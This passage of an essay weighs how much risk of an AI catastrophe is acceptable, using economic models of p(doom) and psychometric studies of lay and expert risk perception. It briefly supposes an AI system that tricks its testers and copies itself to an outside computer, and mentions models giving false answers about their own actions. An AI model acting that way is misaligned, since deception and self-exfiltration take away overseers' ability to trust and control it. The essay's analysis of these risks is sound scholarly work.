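The answer also depends on which options the planner considers. Fischhoff and colleagues found that how people define a problem, including which options they list, often determines the decision. In Jones's model the planner adopts the AI now or never, although Jones remarks that waiting until the risk is lower may be better. Suppose that the risk is 4% today and would fall to 1% after ten years of safety research. With γ = 2 and no change in mortality, total welfare is 325 if people never adopt the AI, 328 if they adopt it now and 333 if they wait. A 4% risk is then acceptable if the only alternative is never to adopt the AI, but not if people can wait. On the same assumptions, waiting is better than adopting now if it would bring the risk below about 2.9%. How much ten years of research would reduce the risk is a hard factual question, and planners have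 little reason to investigate it unless they consider waiting.

### A much stricter answer from similar assumptions

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make a similar calculation and reach a far stricter limit. ("p(doom)" is common shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) They suppose that AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and raises growth from 1.75% a year to 30%, unless it turns out to have the wrong goals and kills everyone immediately. With γ = 1 and a discount rate of 3%, their planner would accept a 45% risk. The limit falls to 0.28% with γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, and to about 0.001% (roughly 1 in 87,000) with γ = 2. They contrast such limits with the risks of about 10% to 25% that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned in interviews.

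At γ = 2, Growiec and Prettner's limit is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%, even though they expect AI to bring much faster growth. The main reason is that they value life far more highly. Jones bases the value of a year of life on the sums that US policymakers use. Growiec and Prettner instead assume that death gives the same welfare as living at bare subsistence, and their results correspond to a starting consumption about 47,000 times the subsistence level, as though an American could survive on about a dollar a year. With γ = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model.

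Part of this disagreement is factual. A person needs far more than a dollar a year to survive. If subsistence costs about $1,000 a year, consumption today is about 47 times the subsistence level, and their formula gives a limit of about 1.2% with γ = 2 and about 9% with γ = 1.5, much closer to Jones's limits. The other part is ethical, since no evidence could show that dying is exactly as bad as living in destitution.

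Their paper also illustrates how much the acceptable risk depends on the alternative. With γ = 1, the planner who accepts a 45% risk rather than do without AI would also give up 87.5% of everyone's consumption, every year, to remove a 10% risk. These choices are consistent because the alternative to the first risk is a world without AI, while the alternative to the second is a world with safe AI, which is so rich that removing the risk is worth losing most of its consumption.

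Growiec and Prettner note that economists estimate γ from individuals' choices about their own money, and it is not obvious that the same value should apply to humanity's willingness to risk extinction. People may be more willing to risk their own lives than the survival of the species, because others live on after an individual dies. They also warn that a few political leaders and chief executives may end up making the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take existential risks.

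### Could economists simply measure people's values?

A defender of cost-benefit analysis can accept all of this and still call the question technical. Economists estimate γ and the value of a life from how people behave, for example from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, rather than from their own moral opinions. The values in the calculation are the public's own, and the rest is measurement and arithmetic.

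This is a good reply to anyone who thinks economists impose their ethics on everyone else. It also has an advantage over opinion polls, because turning down a dangerous job means giving up real money and answering a poll does not. Behaviour can also expose an unreasonable assumption. Nobody pays for safety as though a year of life were worth 47,000 years of consumption, which is a reason to distrust the strictest of Growiec and Prettner's limits.

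Yet empirical estimates of γ are consistent with very different levels of acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner use values from 0.7 to 2, a range they say comfortably includes the reasonable estimates from empirical research. With 30% growth and 3% discounting, a planner with a γ of 0.7 would accept any risk short of certain extinction, while a planner with a γ of 2 would refuse a risk of 1 in 80,000.

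Different kinds of behaviour also imply different values for a life. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the same $10 million a life and infers that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Jones also reports that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million a life, removing that risk would have been worth $30,000 a person, but 4% of output came to less than $4,000. Part of the gap arises because Covid mainly killed old people, who had fewer years to lose. Even so, an analyst who wants to know what Americans would give up to avoid an AI catastrophe has to decide whether the $10 million figure or the Covid response is the better guide.

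There is also no behaviour to observe for extinction itself. Workers who accept a higher wage for a dangerous job show what they want for themselves when the risk is small and other people will survive them. Their choices do not reveal whether they think the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Measurement also cannot show how to combine the preferences of the person whose limit is 10% with those of the person whose limit is 2.4%.

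So the reply does not refute premise 1, because if economists calculate the acceptable risk from what people care about, the answer still depends on values. The reply does challenge the need to ask people directly, since experts might learn more by watching them. Fischhoff agreed in 1994 that nobody can interview every citizen about every technology, because people need long, careful interviews to work out what they think about such trade-offs. But he thought experts still needed such interviews, because risk professionals disagree with each other about what the public wants, and they have too little contact with the public, and live too differently, to know.

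### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers of science have objected that measuring risk cannot be free of values either. Fischhoff and colleagues made a version of this point. They thought that trying to separate facts from values makes debates much clearer, but that a clean separation is often impossible because people's values affect which facts they look for and how they interpret them.

The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in 1953. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner argued that we need more confidence to conclude that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than to conclude that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

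The same decision comes up in testing AI. Suppose a regulator requires that a system fail less than once in a million uses, and engineers test it repeatedly without seeing a failure. They need about 3 million tests to be 95% confident that it meets the standard, and about 6.9 million to be 99.9% confident. Engineers can calculate both numbers, but the calculation doesn't determine which level of confidence the regulator should demand. Demanding more delays a system that may save lives, while demanding less lets through more systems that will kill people.

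Even the wording of a rule can contain a value judgment. OpenAI acted on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold. If its rule had required proof, it might not have acted on the same test results.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. This would preserve the division of labour on which the argument for lay judgment relies. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the claim that the probability is 2%, and must have decided that there was enough evidence for it.

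Heather Douglas, a philosopher who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, showed how early such decisions begin. In the studies she examined of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, pathologists had looked at slides of liver tissue from the same rats on several occasions and disagreed about how many showed cancer. They had to classify the doubtful cases before anyone could estimate a probability. Counting those cases as cancer protects public health but may subject industry to needless regulation. People who test AI models face a similar choice when a model gives a false answer about its own actions. They have to decide whether to record a deception or a mistake, and any estimate of how often models deceive people depends on their choice.

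Douglas argued that values can help determine how much evidence scientists require but cannot replace evidence. A researcher who dreads an AI catastrophe may reasonably want stronger proof that a model is safe, but the dread is no reason to think the model is dangerous.

This objection strengthens premise 1, because it implies that estimating a risk involves value judgments, just as deciding whether to accept it does. It is a bigger problem for the idea that experts can give the public a neutral number. Suppose experts think the risk of a catastrophe is about 1% but report 3% to be cautious. A citizen who would accept a risk of up to 2% will then reject the project, even though that limit already allowed for caution, so caution counts twice. Experts can reduce the problem by giving a range and explaining how they treated doubtful cases, so that others can see what a less cautious reading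 would give.

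## How do laypeople judge risk?

Someone who receives an expert's estimate of AI risk still has to interpret it. Premise 3 of the argument is that laypeople can do this adequately. Research in the psychometric paradigm provides evidence about this because it examines what people mean when they call one thing riskier than another.

### Reading preferences from accident records

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr judged new risks by existing ones, arguing that society had found acceptable balances between technology's benefits and costs by trial and error. If so, an analyst can find the acceptable level of risk from accident statistics, just by comparing how many people an activity kills with how much it benefits society.

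Starr used data on miners' wages, which were higher where accidents were more frequent, and on a set of everyday activities and technologies, for which he estimated the risk of death and the benefit in dollars per person. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his three main results. The public seems willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes about eight times the risk acceptable. People also seem to judge other risks against the chance of dying from disease.

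The first result would be very useful for setting a limit on AI risk if it were reliable. Nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe, so the risk is involuntary. If solo climbers accept a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year, dividing by Starr's ratio of about 1,000 gives a limit for AI of about 1 in 100,000 a year for each person.

Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data and got very different results. For voluntary activities, the risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary ones, Starr had only four data points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit. Without that point, the risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit. Doubling the benefit would justify 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and 64 times the risk for involuntary ones. The two curves also cross, so there is no fixed ratio, such as 1,000,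 between voluntary and involuntary risks.

The data points were unreliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how much of the economy depends on it, but the whole output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries came to only about $100 a person. Miners' wages were also a problem, because most of a wage pays for the work, not the danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary work, the third-power curve became a nearly straight line.

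Otway and Cohen also pointed out that people respond to the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one, and that people may take a risk for prestige. Starr had included caveats of his own. Otway and Cohen agreed with him that people care whether they can control or avoid a risk, and doubted only that anyone could quantify this.

### Asking people directly

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs gave a questionnaire to 76 people: members of the Oregon branch of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and some of their husbands. The participants judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. The instructions called this "a difficult, if not impossible, task", but compared it to voting on laws about nuclear power or road safety, which people also have to do without all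 the relevant information.

In the first task, one group judged only risks and the other only benefits. The risk group considered the chance of dying from each activity, including deaths among bystanders and workers. Electricity, for instance, endangers the miners who dig coal for power plants as well as people who could get a shock. Each person ranked the 30 activities, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that an activity that seemed twice as risky got 20. The benefit group scored the activities in the same way, considering jobs, money, enjoyment and contributions to health.

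Participants then judged whether the present risk of each activity was acceptable. The instructions defined an acceptable level as "good enough", meaning that more safety would not be worth what it would take to achieve. Participants who thought an activity too risky wrote down how many times safer it would have to be, and those who thought it safer than necessary wrote down how many times riskier it could be. The researchers used these answers to calculate an adjustment factor. A factor of 3 means that the risk should fall to a third of its present level, 0.5 means that it could double, and 1 means that it is acceptable as it is.

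Dividing an activity's perceived risk by how many times safer people want it to be gives the acceptable level. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated an earlier study with Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants gave nuclear power an average perceived risk of 64 and wanted it to be 2.5 times safer, so its acceptable level was about 25.5, slightly below the level they accepted for electric power in general (30.6). They wanted motor vehicles to be almost eight times safer, which lowers the score from 50 to 6.3, and they thought pesticides could be somewhat riskier than they are.

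These scores only compare activities with one another, so nobody can convert a score of 25.5 into a limit such as 1 in a million a year.

In 1978, the original participants judged that an activity should be safer in half of cases, that its risk was acceptable in 40%, and that it could be riskier in 10%. This counts against Starr's premise, because people evidently put up with many risks that they do not think acceptable. Participants accepted somewhat higher levels of risk from more beneficial activities, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups (0 means no relation, and 1 a perfect one).

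### Dread risk and unknown risk

In the last task, participants rated every activity on nine scales from 1 to 7, each for a different feature of the risk. These are the averages for three of the activities in the 2013 study by Fox-Glassman and Weber:

| Meaning of 1 and 7 | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1), involuntary (7) | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Immediate (1), delayed (7) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
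| Known (1) or not known (7) to the people exposed | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Known (1) or not known (7) to science | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Uncontrollable (1), controllable (7) | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| New (1), old (7) | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Kills people one at a time (1), kills many at once (7) | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Common (1), dreaded (7) | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Certain not to be fatal (1), certain to be fatal (7) | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

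People dread nuclear power but not X-rays, though both expose them to radiation. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) suggested that nuclear power's association with nuclear weapons may explain the difference.

The nine scales overlap. For example, people tend to rate new hazards as poorly known. Researchers therefore use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to reduce the scales to a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions captured 80% of the variation in the ratings in 1978 and 84% in 2013. One, dread risk, is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, such as nuclear power and commercial aviation. The other, unknown risk, is high for hazards that seem new, unobservable and poorly understood, or whose effects come late. Food colouring rates high on unknown risk, though hardly anyone dreads it.

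The characteristics that make up each dimension have changed somewhat over time. In 1978, ratings for catastrophic potential and gut-level dread belonged about equally to both dimensions, but in 2013 they belonged clearly to dread risk. Involuntariness was split between the two in 2013.

### Riskiness and the number of deaths

In *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 summary of this research in *Science*, Slovic reported that the higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier laypeople considered it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts seemed to use the word "risk" differently. In a 1979 comparison by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, the ratings of 15 experts closely followed annual deaths from each activity, with a correlation of 0.92, while lay ratings followed deaths only loosely.

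Laypeople's ignorance of how many people each activity kills explains at most part of their disagreement with experts, because their ratings also departed from their own estimates of deaths. League members and students thought that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than any of the other 29 activities, but still rated it the riskiest. The experts ranked it 20th. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, concluded that laypeople also consider dread, the potential for catastrophe and the risk to future generations. This doesn't establish whether these are good reasons to rate a risk higher.

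Part of the gap may still come from beliefs about facts. According to *Facts vs. Fears*, opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. Suppose someone believes that reactors kill nobody in a normal year, but that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, which a question about an average year would miss. This person could rate nuclear power as high-risk by applying ordinary arithmetic to a pessimistic estimate. Catastrophic AI risk is an extreme case of this, because nearly all of the expected deaths come from an event that has never happened.

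Laypeople also make mistakes about deaths. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. They usually knew which causes were the most and least common, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, which killed about 15 times as many, and murder about as many as stroke, which killed 11 times as many.

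The researchers blamed people's errors on the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Two American newspapers they examined carried about three times as many articles about murders as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates of how often each cause killed matched the newspapers' coverage quite closely, though editors may also choose stories to suit their readers' interests.

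The availability heuristic could lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk of AI. In the 1970s, biologists publicly discussed the hypothetical dangers of genetic engineering, and some regretted it when the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. Films and detailed stories about hostile machines could likewise make an AI catastrophe seem more likely than it is. But people who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one, and people who reason about AI the same way will expect no catastrophe.

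### The same questions 35 years later

Fox-Glassman and Weber kept the 1978 questions almost unchanged, but their participants were more varied. They recruited 83 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and dropped eight who were not reading the instructions. That left 33 people who judged risks and 42 who judged benefits. These participants were better spread across the country than the Oregon group, although 52% were Democrats, compared with 31% of Americans.

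The activities ranked in much the same order in both studies, with correlations of 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for benefit, and the same two dimensions emerged. Nuclear power had become more familiar, falling from an outlier on unknown risk to 10th out of 30, while vaccinations had risen on both dimensions.

The results on acceptability replicated less well. In 1978 people wanted the biggest reductions for the activities they considered riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 between perceived risk and the adjustment factor. In 2013 these correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. The tendency to accept more risk from more beneficial activities had also disappeared. The 2013 participants called 66% of present risks acceptable, perhaps because many activities had become safer or because the League's members had been unusually concerned about the environment.

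The two dimensions also explained 60% of the variation between activities in perceived risk, but only 21% of the variation in acceptable risk. Dread raised the perceived risk of an activity but had no significant effect on the level of risk that people would accept. Activities that scored high on unknown risk seemed less risky on average, and many of them, like food colouring, are hazards that people do not expect to die from.

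The acceptable level has another weakness as a measure of what people want. In two thirds of their answers, people said the present risk was fine, which gives a factor of 1 and makes the acceptable level equal to the perceived one. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, 77, and a factor of only 1.1, so they also had the highest acceptable level, 68, compared with 12 for vaccinations. Surely few Americans would willingly bear more risk from guns than from vaccines. Respondents may just have thought that making guns safer would cost too much or require laws they opposed.

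This method would be even harder to use for AI, because people disagree so much about the present risk. If two people say AI should be ten times safer, but one believes the risk of catastrophe is 10% and the other 0.1%, their limits are 1% and 0.01%.

### What the averages hide

With about 75 participants in each study, Fox-Glassman and Weber considered the samples too small for precise comparisons. They also warned that averages hide differences between individuals. For example, if one person wants handguns to be ten times safer and another would let them be ten times riskier, their adjustment factors are 10 and 0.1. The researchers combined factors with the geometric mean, which here is √(10 × 0.1) = 1. That would suggest that the present risk is acceptable, although neither person gave that answer. Likewise, if half the public would accept a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe and the other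 half only one in a million, the geometric mean is about 0.03%, which neither half chose as its limit.

Averages can also make the two dimensions seem to explain more than they do. If everyone considers nuclear power both more dreadful and riskier than bicycles, average dread and average perceived risk will match well across activities, even if the people who dread nuclear power most rate it no riskier than their neighbours do. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, examined individual answers in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) and reported that the usual psychometric scales explained only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk. He also argued that the scales leave out things that matter to people, such as the feeling that a technology tampers with nature. The psychometric paradigm therefore explains differences in public fear between technologies better than it explains why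 some voters fear AI and others do not.

### Do experts really judge differently?

There is only weak evidence that experts judge risk by counting deaths while laypeople respond to dread. Sjöberg criticised this evidence in *The Allegedly Simple Structure of Experts' Risk Perception* (2002), partly because it came from just fifteen people in varied professions. They were unlikely to be experts on all the risks they rated, which ranged from food colouring to mountain climbing.

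Gene Rowe and George Wright's *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public, and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic characteristics that are related to judgments of risk. If men tend to rate risks lower than women do, for example, a panel of mostly male engineers will tend to rate them lower than the public does, even if their training makes no difference.

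Experts make some of the same mistakes when they have to go beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a chart of reasons a car might not start and estimated how often each was to blame. Some people saw a chart with half of the reasons missing. They should have assigned the missing share to "all other problems", which for one such chart meant raising that category sixfold, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. In another test, seven internationally known engineers each gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the height at which an embankment would collapse, and none of the ranges contained it. A risk model that omits a route to AI catastrophe could mislead experts as the incomplete chart misled the mechanics.

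Experts may still know more than laypeople about their own subject. But the idea that experts judge risk by calm calculation and the public by emotion has much less support than its popularity suggests.

### Where AI falls

Several recent studies apply the psychometric paradigm to AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) studies the general public, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares Germany with China, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the public with academic AI experts. These studies focus on how people weigh AI's risks against its benefits, but do not place AI on the dimensions of dread and unknown risk.

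Laypeople would probably rate the risk of an AI catastrophe high on both dimensions, as they did nuclear power in 1978. Such a catastrophe would by definition kill many people at once or put events beyond human control. The risk is new, hardly anyone would have chosen it, and even experts understand it poorly. But a questionnaire that asks only about "AI" may get quite different answers, because many people will think of a chatbot that they choose to use and can switch off. Ratings for nuclear power and X-rays, which both involve radiation, differ at least that much.

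The closest evidence comes from *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024), a survey in which 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts rated the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks. Both groups rated existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, as less likely but more damaging than economic or ethical harms. Voters can therefore distinguish how severe an outcome is from how likely it is, at least when asked about each separately, which is evidence for premise 3.

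Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more damaging than the experts did. The gap in impact was about twice the gap in likelihood, and it was especially wide for deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons. This fits the research on dread, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they cannot tell whether voters exaggerate the dangers or experts play down risks they may be creating. The expert sample is also weak. The researchers emailed 8,000 authors of machine-learning papers to get 120 participants, and 99 of the 118 who finished were men, which raises the problem that Rowe and Wright identified.

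*Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) found that laypeople and experts gave similar estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction. It used data from a 2023 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, in which 912 college graduates put the probability of this happening by 2100 at 2%. The median was 3% among AI experts and 2% among experts on other existential risks. Only the "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, were much more optimistic, at 0.38%. Mandel contrasts these results with views of nuclear power, which the public has tended to consider far more dangerous than experts do.

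The two results conflict because Gruetzemacher's voters rated existential risks as more likely than the experts did. The difference may come from who took part. Karger's AI experts had joined a project about existential risk, so they may worry more about extinction than the typical author of a machine-learning paper, and college graduates are not typical voters. Mandel also cautions that it is unclear why experts and the public agree, so they may have reached similar numbers for different reasons. Still, if graduates and AI experts both put the risk at 2% or 3%, graduates cannot be refusing it because they overestimate its probability.

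## Do lay criteria for risk express values or mistakes?

Laypeople's ratings of risk follow a pattern that death counts do not explain, but a consistent pattern can still be a mistake. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) reports a Canadian survey in which 56% of the public, but only 9% of toxicologists, agreed that natural chemicals are less harmful than man-made ones. Premise 2 holds that such experts have no special authority over values, which leaves open whether the public's criteria for risk are reasonable.

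One way to test a lay criterion for risk is to imagine that everybody knew exactly how likely a harm was and how many people it would kill. If the criterion would still matter, it is a moral reason. If it would stop mattering, people were using it as a substitute for missing facts. If people would still respond to it but couldn't defend it, it is a bias.

### The case for lay rationality

Analysts who measure risk by counting deaths have to choose what to count. Slovic (2010), in *The Psychology of Risk*, gives the example of coal mining, which between 1950 and 1970 became much safer per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous per miner. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal may prefer the first measure, and a union leader the second. Counting lost years of life gives the young more weight than counting deaths does, so experts who treat all deaths as equal have made a value judgment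 too. Slovic concluded in earlier work that the public's idea of risk reflects "legitimate concerns that are typically omitted from expert risk assessments".

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette went further in *Risk and Rationality* (1991). She argued that people who reject a risk that experts call small may be objecting that it is unfairly distributed or that nobody asked them. She also thought that when probabilities are very uncertain, it is rational to guard against the worst outcome rather than pursue the best average outcome. By that reasoning, a citizen may refuse a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe because the 1% estimate is so uncertain. But the rule gives little guidance when both options could end in disaster, for instance if stopping AI research left the world open to a pandemic that AI would have prevented.

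*Reinventing the Regulatory State* (Pildes and Sunstein 1995) lists eight things besides the number of deaths that laypeople consider when they judge risks, and argues that lay judgments can be "richer and more rational" than those of experts. In one example, research scientists and the assistants who clean up after them are exposed to the same laboratory chemicals. The scientists find the risk more acceptable because they chose the work and get satisfaction and prestige from it. A regulator who assumes that both groups value safety equally will therefore misjudge at least one of them.

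Pildes and Sunstein did not want officials to defer to the public on everything. Officials should correct people who overestimate the danger of a landfill because they remember a notorious one. But when people know the facts and weigh them differently, a democracy should respect their values. Often nobody can tell in advance which is happening, so officials have to ask people for their reasons.

### Do people really use these criteria?

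Six years later, in *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) was much more sceptical. He points out that the psychologists chose the scales on which people rated hazards. Someone who fears a hazard because they think it kills many people may then rate it badly on every scale. In one of Slovic's lists of 90 hazards, laypeople ranked smoking 9th and marijuana 85th. Smoking is not obviously less voluntary or less fair than marijuana, so people may have believed, correctly or not, that it kills far more users.

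The political scientist Howard Margolis offers another explanation in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*. He disputes that laypeople have a richer sense of risk than experts. As Sunstein summarises his view, laypeople are more fearful than experts when they notice a thing's dangers and overlook its benefits. For example, parents in New York demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, although experts thought the risk was small. Once the work had closed the schools for weeks, many changed their minds.

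Neither values nor mistakes explain every lay judgment about risk. The League of Women Voters members who rated nuclear power the riskiest activity did not overestimate its death toll in a typical year. Pildes and Sunstein cite a survey of residents who had attended public hearings about pollution from the company ASARCO. How well the residents knew the facts made little difference to how much risk they would tolerate. Their values may have determined their answers, or they may have paid too little attention to the facts.

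Margolis's explanation suggests that surveys about AI could mislead. A question that describes a catastrophe but never mentions medical advances leaves out what people might give up to avoid the danger, as the asbestos debate did before the schools closed.

### Choice, fairness and control

Most people think it is worse to impose a danger on someone than to let them choose it, and knowing the exact probability would not change their view. Voluntariness is therefore a moral reason, though philosophers disagree about when a risk requires consent. It is also a matter of degree. Sunstein observes that people can avoid pesticides by buying different food, while many smokers cannot quit and many commuters have to drive. He would ask instead whether people know about a risk and how much they would have to give up to avoid it. By both tests, an AI catastrophe is about as involuntary as a risk can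 be, since many people have never considered it and nobody could escape it, whatever they gave up.

Voluntariness is also a proxy for benefits. People who ski evidently enjoy it, and that enjoyment is part of the reason to tolerate the risk. An analyst who has already counted AI's benefits should not count a lack of benefit again by treating the risk as worse because it is involuntary.

It is harder to say how much extra weight an involuntary risk deserves, and people who agree that choice matters could still set very different limits. Starr's ratio was about 1,000. According to Sunstein, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued the benefits of reducing arsenic in drinking water, it tested the effect of adding 7% because people could neither choose nor control their exposure. If someone would accept a 1% risk that everyone exposed had chosen, Starr's ratio would lower their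 limit for an imposed risk to 0.001%, while the EPA's adjustment would lower it to 0.93%.

Fairness would also matter to people who knew all the facts, because a count of expected deaths leaves out whether the people who die stood to benefit. An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone, but the benefits of AI may go mainly to the owners of AI companies and the citizens of rich countries. That is a reason to demand lower risk or more widely shared benefits. But fairness can be a reason against caution too. If rich countries delay AI for their own safety, much of the harm falls on people who would otherwise have been cured of tuberculosis or malaria.

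Control is mostly a proxy for how dangerous a risk is. A driver can slow down in fog and an airline passenger cannot, so control does reduce the danger for people who use it well. It becomes a bias when people feel more in control than they are. Sunstein notes that many car accidents involve a driver who was not at fault. With AI, control depends on whether anyone could notice a failure in time and shut the system down. This affects the probability of a catastrophe, so experts should already have included it in their estimates.

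Yet loss of control can also be a harm in itself. If humanity survived under machines it could not overrule, it would have lost the power to decide its own future, and a count of deaths would not include that harm.

### A thousand deaths at once

Many people think that an accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Some analysts have expressed this by setting the social cost of an accident with N deaths at N^α. If α = 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If α = 1.2, the single accident is about four times as bad as the separate ones combined, and if α = 2, it is 1,000 times as bad. The Dutch nuclear limit corresponds to α = 2.

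The best argument for a higher α is that disasters destroy more than individual lives. Pildes and Sunstein describe a dam collapse at Buffalo Creek that killed 120 people and left 4,000 homeless. Almost two years later, psychiatric researchers found that survivors had lost their sense of direction and their ties to family and neighbours. The same number of deaths in road accidents across a country would not have had this effect.

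The argument against this weighting is that each victim loses just as much in a small accident as in a large one. Imagine a government that can prevent either one accident that would kill 100 people or fifty accidents that would kill 10 each. With α = 2, the single accident counts as 100² = 10,000 and the fifty accidents together count as 50 × 10² = 5,000, so the government would save 100 people and let 500 die. Sarah Lichtenstein, one of the psychologists who developed the psychometric paradigm, and her colleagues later argued that officials have a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible, which implies α = 1.

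An analyst can count the harm at Buffalo Creek without changing the value of a death, by listing the lost homes and broken communities as separate harms. This is also more accurate, because 120 strangers on an aircraft may come from 50 towns, and their deaths would not destroy any of those towns.

*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) rejected all formulas based on the number of deaths, N, partly because an accident can be a signal of future trouble. Slovic's later article compares a train wreck that kills many people with a small incident at a laboratory that alters DNA. People understand trains, so they learn little about future risk from the wreck, while the laboratory incident may be the first sign of a much larger danger. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but it led to stricter regulation and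 reduced the use of reactors around the world.

It is reasonable to respond to a signal when facts are missing. If an AI system tricked its testers and copied itself to an outside computer, it might harm nobody, and N^α would be zero for any positive α. The incident would still be a reason to raise the estimated risk of every similar system. But people can overreact to signals. If officials count the effects of public alarm as part of the harm, even an unjustified panic will seem justified, because the panic itself adds to the harm.

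### Extinction and future generations

The arguments from signals and broken communities apply to an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but not to extinction, which would leave no one to learn from it or to mourn. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. If humanity survived at its present size for another 10,000 years and people lived 80 years on average, about a trillion more people would be born, 125 times as many as extinction would kill.

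Some philosophers reply that people who never exist cannot be harmed, so they consider extinction roughly as bad as 8 billion deaths and the loss of the projects those people cared about. Knowing the exact probability of extinction would not help settle this disagreement, so concern for future generations passes the test for a moral reason. Future people also cannot vote or agree to the risk, although many would enjoy AI's benefits if it went well.

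It is less clear that laypeople apply this concern for future generations consistently. In 1987 the EPA's staff ranked 31 environmental problems and put global warming, which mostly threatens later generations, near the top. But Passell (1989) reports in *The Risk Debate* that the agency spent much of its money and effort on lesser problems such as toxic waste dumps, and that the staff described the agency's priorities as closer to public opinion than to its own estimates of risk. Few Americans may have known much about global warming in 1987, but people can care about future generations and still overlook the greatest risks to them.

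### Dread and newness

Dread is the weakest criterion, mainly because its meaning is unclear. Sunstein asks whether it is surprising that people fear things they find frightening. If dread just means fear, it cannot show that the fear is reasonable. The scale that Slovic and his colleagues used also treats "common" as the opposite of "dreaded", although cancer is both.

Sunstein suggests that a dreaded risk might be one that involves great suffering before death. That would be a moral reason to give the risk more weight, and it fits evidence that people will pay more to avoid dying of cancer than of heart disease. But it would not apply to all AI risks, because an AI catastrophe could kill people slowly through famine or quickly through a weapon. An analyst should consider the suffering in each scenario, not how frightening the word "AI" sounds.

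Dying from a new technology is no worse than dying from an old one, so newness is not in itself a moral reason to treat a risk differently. But newness is often a good sign that risk estimates are unreliable, because nobody has long experience with the hazard. Once experts have widened their range of estimates to allow for this, adding a further penalty would count the uncertainty twice. Preferring what is familiar can also be dangerous. Passell reports that the chemical company Monsanto developed a safer substitute for asbestos in brake linings but did not sell it, for fear that juries would find it not safe enough. AI is new enough that its newness should matter a good deal now, but it should matter less as evidence accumulates, whereas fairness and choice should matter just as much as before.

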